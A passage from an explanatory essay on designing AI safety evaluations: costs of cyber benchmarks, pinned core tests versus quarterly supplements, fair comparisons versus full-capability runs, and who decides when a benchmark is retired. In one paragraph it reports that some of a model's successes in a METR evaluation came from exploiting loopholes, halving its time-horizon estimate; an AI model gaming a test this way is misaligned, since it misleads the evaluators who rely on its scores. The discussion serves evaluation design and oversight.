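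Money also limits how often tests can change, especially cyber tests. Axios reports that someone asked the evaluation company EquiStamp to build a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark using serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said the company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. At that price, a quarterly supplement with 20 of them would cost $4 million to $8 million a year, not counting the cost of running the models. The institute in the example would have to rely mostly on flaws it had planted itself and save real ones for a few tasks. That would make the tests less realistic, and models may recognize planted flaws more easily.

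### Fair comparisons and full capability

Evaluators can avoid some double work by deciding what each run is for. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes comparisons between models from claims about what one model can do. For a comparison, the evaluator should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one harness or a set chosen in advance. For a claim about capability, the evaluator should use the strongest setup a capable user could reasonably have. A test of safeguards should likewise use the strongest attack a realistic attacker could make.

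The pinned core is for comparisons, so the institute should run it with the same token limit every time. Decisions about safeguards need a second run with the strongest setup. OpenAI cites an AISI test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends reporting such a result as a lower bound. If the institute applied its threshold only to the pinned run, a model that needed extra safeguards could still score below 50%.

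A stronger setup doesn't always lead to a higher estimate once evaluators check how the model succeeded. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. People who reviewed the runs found that some successes came from exploiting loopholes, and without those successes the estimate fell to about six hours. Checks like this take staff time, which is scarce during a short testing period.

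OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models, but its distinction would help in testing any company's models. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least one baseline for its models through Codex, its own coding agent, which is more debatable. Codex is a realistic choice because many customers use it. But OpenAI can update Codex at any time, so an evaluator who uses it for a comparison has to pin the version. Otherwise, OpenAI could change part of a test of its own models.

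### Could the supplement replace the core?

A supplement contains the newest and probably the hardest tasks, so developers and journalists may pay more attention to it than to the core. Officials might then base decisions on it. The standard they actually used would change every three months, and nobody could compare its results from one year to the next. SWE-bench Verified, a selection of tasks from SWE-bench, similarly replaced the original.

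The institute can reduce this risk by limiting the consequences of a supplement result. In the example, a worrying result leads to an expert review within two weeks, but doesn't automatically put a model over the threshold. This limit also makes sense because scores from so few tasks are imprecise. With 20 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points if the tasks are a random sample of their kind, so two models with the same ability could easily score 15 points apart.

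The review must still be able to require safeguards when a supplement shows that a model can do something dangerous, even if the model's core score looks fine. When two supplements in a row reveal abilities that the core misses, the core is out of date, and the institute should begin to replace it, whatever the best core score is.

### Who decides that a trigger has been met?

Triggers can lead to arguments because some people lose money or prestige when the test changes. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that companies have little reason to give up a benchmark on which their models look good. A benchmark's creators may also defend it to protect their earlier work. A company whose model leads on core 1 could therefore dispute an audit that finds faulty tasks, while a competitor could exaggerate the faults.

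San Joaquin and colleagues list seven reasons for withdrawing a test, including saturation, contamination, wrong answers and a task that no longer matters. They set no numerical limits because they want people to build up precedents, as courts do. This allows for unforeseen cases but leaves much more to argue about than a rule such as "faults in more than 5% of tasks". Li and colleagues suggest that universities and companies agree on shared conditions for updating or retiring a safety benchmark, because the field has no established rules for this.

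Even a numerical trigger can be unclear when results vary by chance. Suppose a trigger requires a model to succeed in at least half of its attempts at a cyber range. A model with a true success rate of 50% would succeed three times or fewer in about 17% of ten-attempt tests. A developer could cite such a result to claim that its model hadn't reached the trigger. The rule therefore has to specify the number of attempts, who runs them and what happens when the result is close to the threshold.

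San Joaquin and colleagues would let benchmark developers and others appeal to a named contact, with a timeline for a decision. A board of independent experts would review disputed cases, and an appeal could lead to a partial withdrawal instead of a full one. This is fair to the people who built the test, but companies could also use appeals to delay a change. If a company releases a new model every two months, a ten-week delay could let it release the next one under the old test.

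For safety tests, the change should therefore take effect while the appeal is under way. annawang also suggests acting before review in emergencies, but to relax a restriction. An auditor could let a developer use a model before its waiting period ends, for example to stop another model that is causing damage, and a standards body would later confirm or cancel the permission. An evaluator could similarly add emergency tasks immediately and have the board review them afterwards. If the board rejects them, it can remove their results without affecting the core score, but the developer may already have delayed a release because of a faulty task. The board should then publish what went wrong, so that developers can see how often emergency tasks are faulty.
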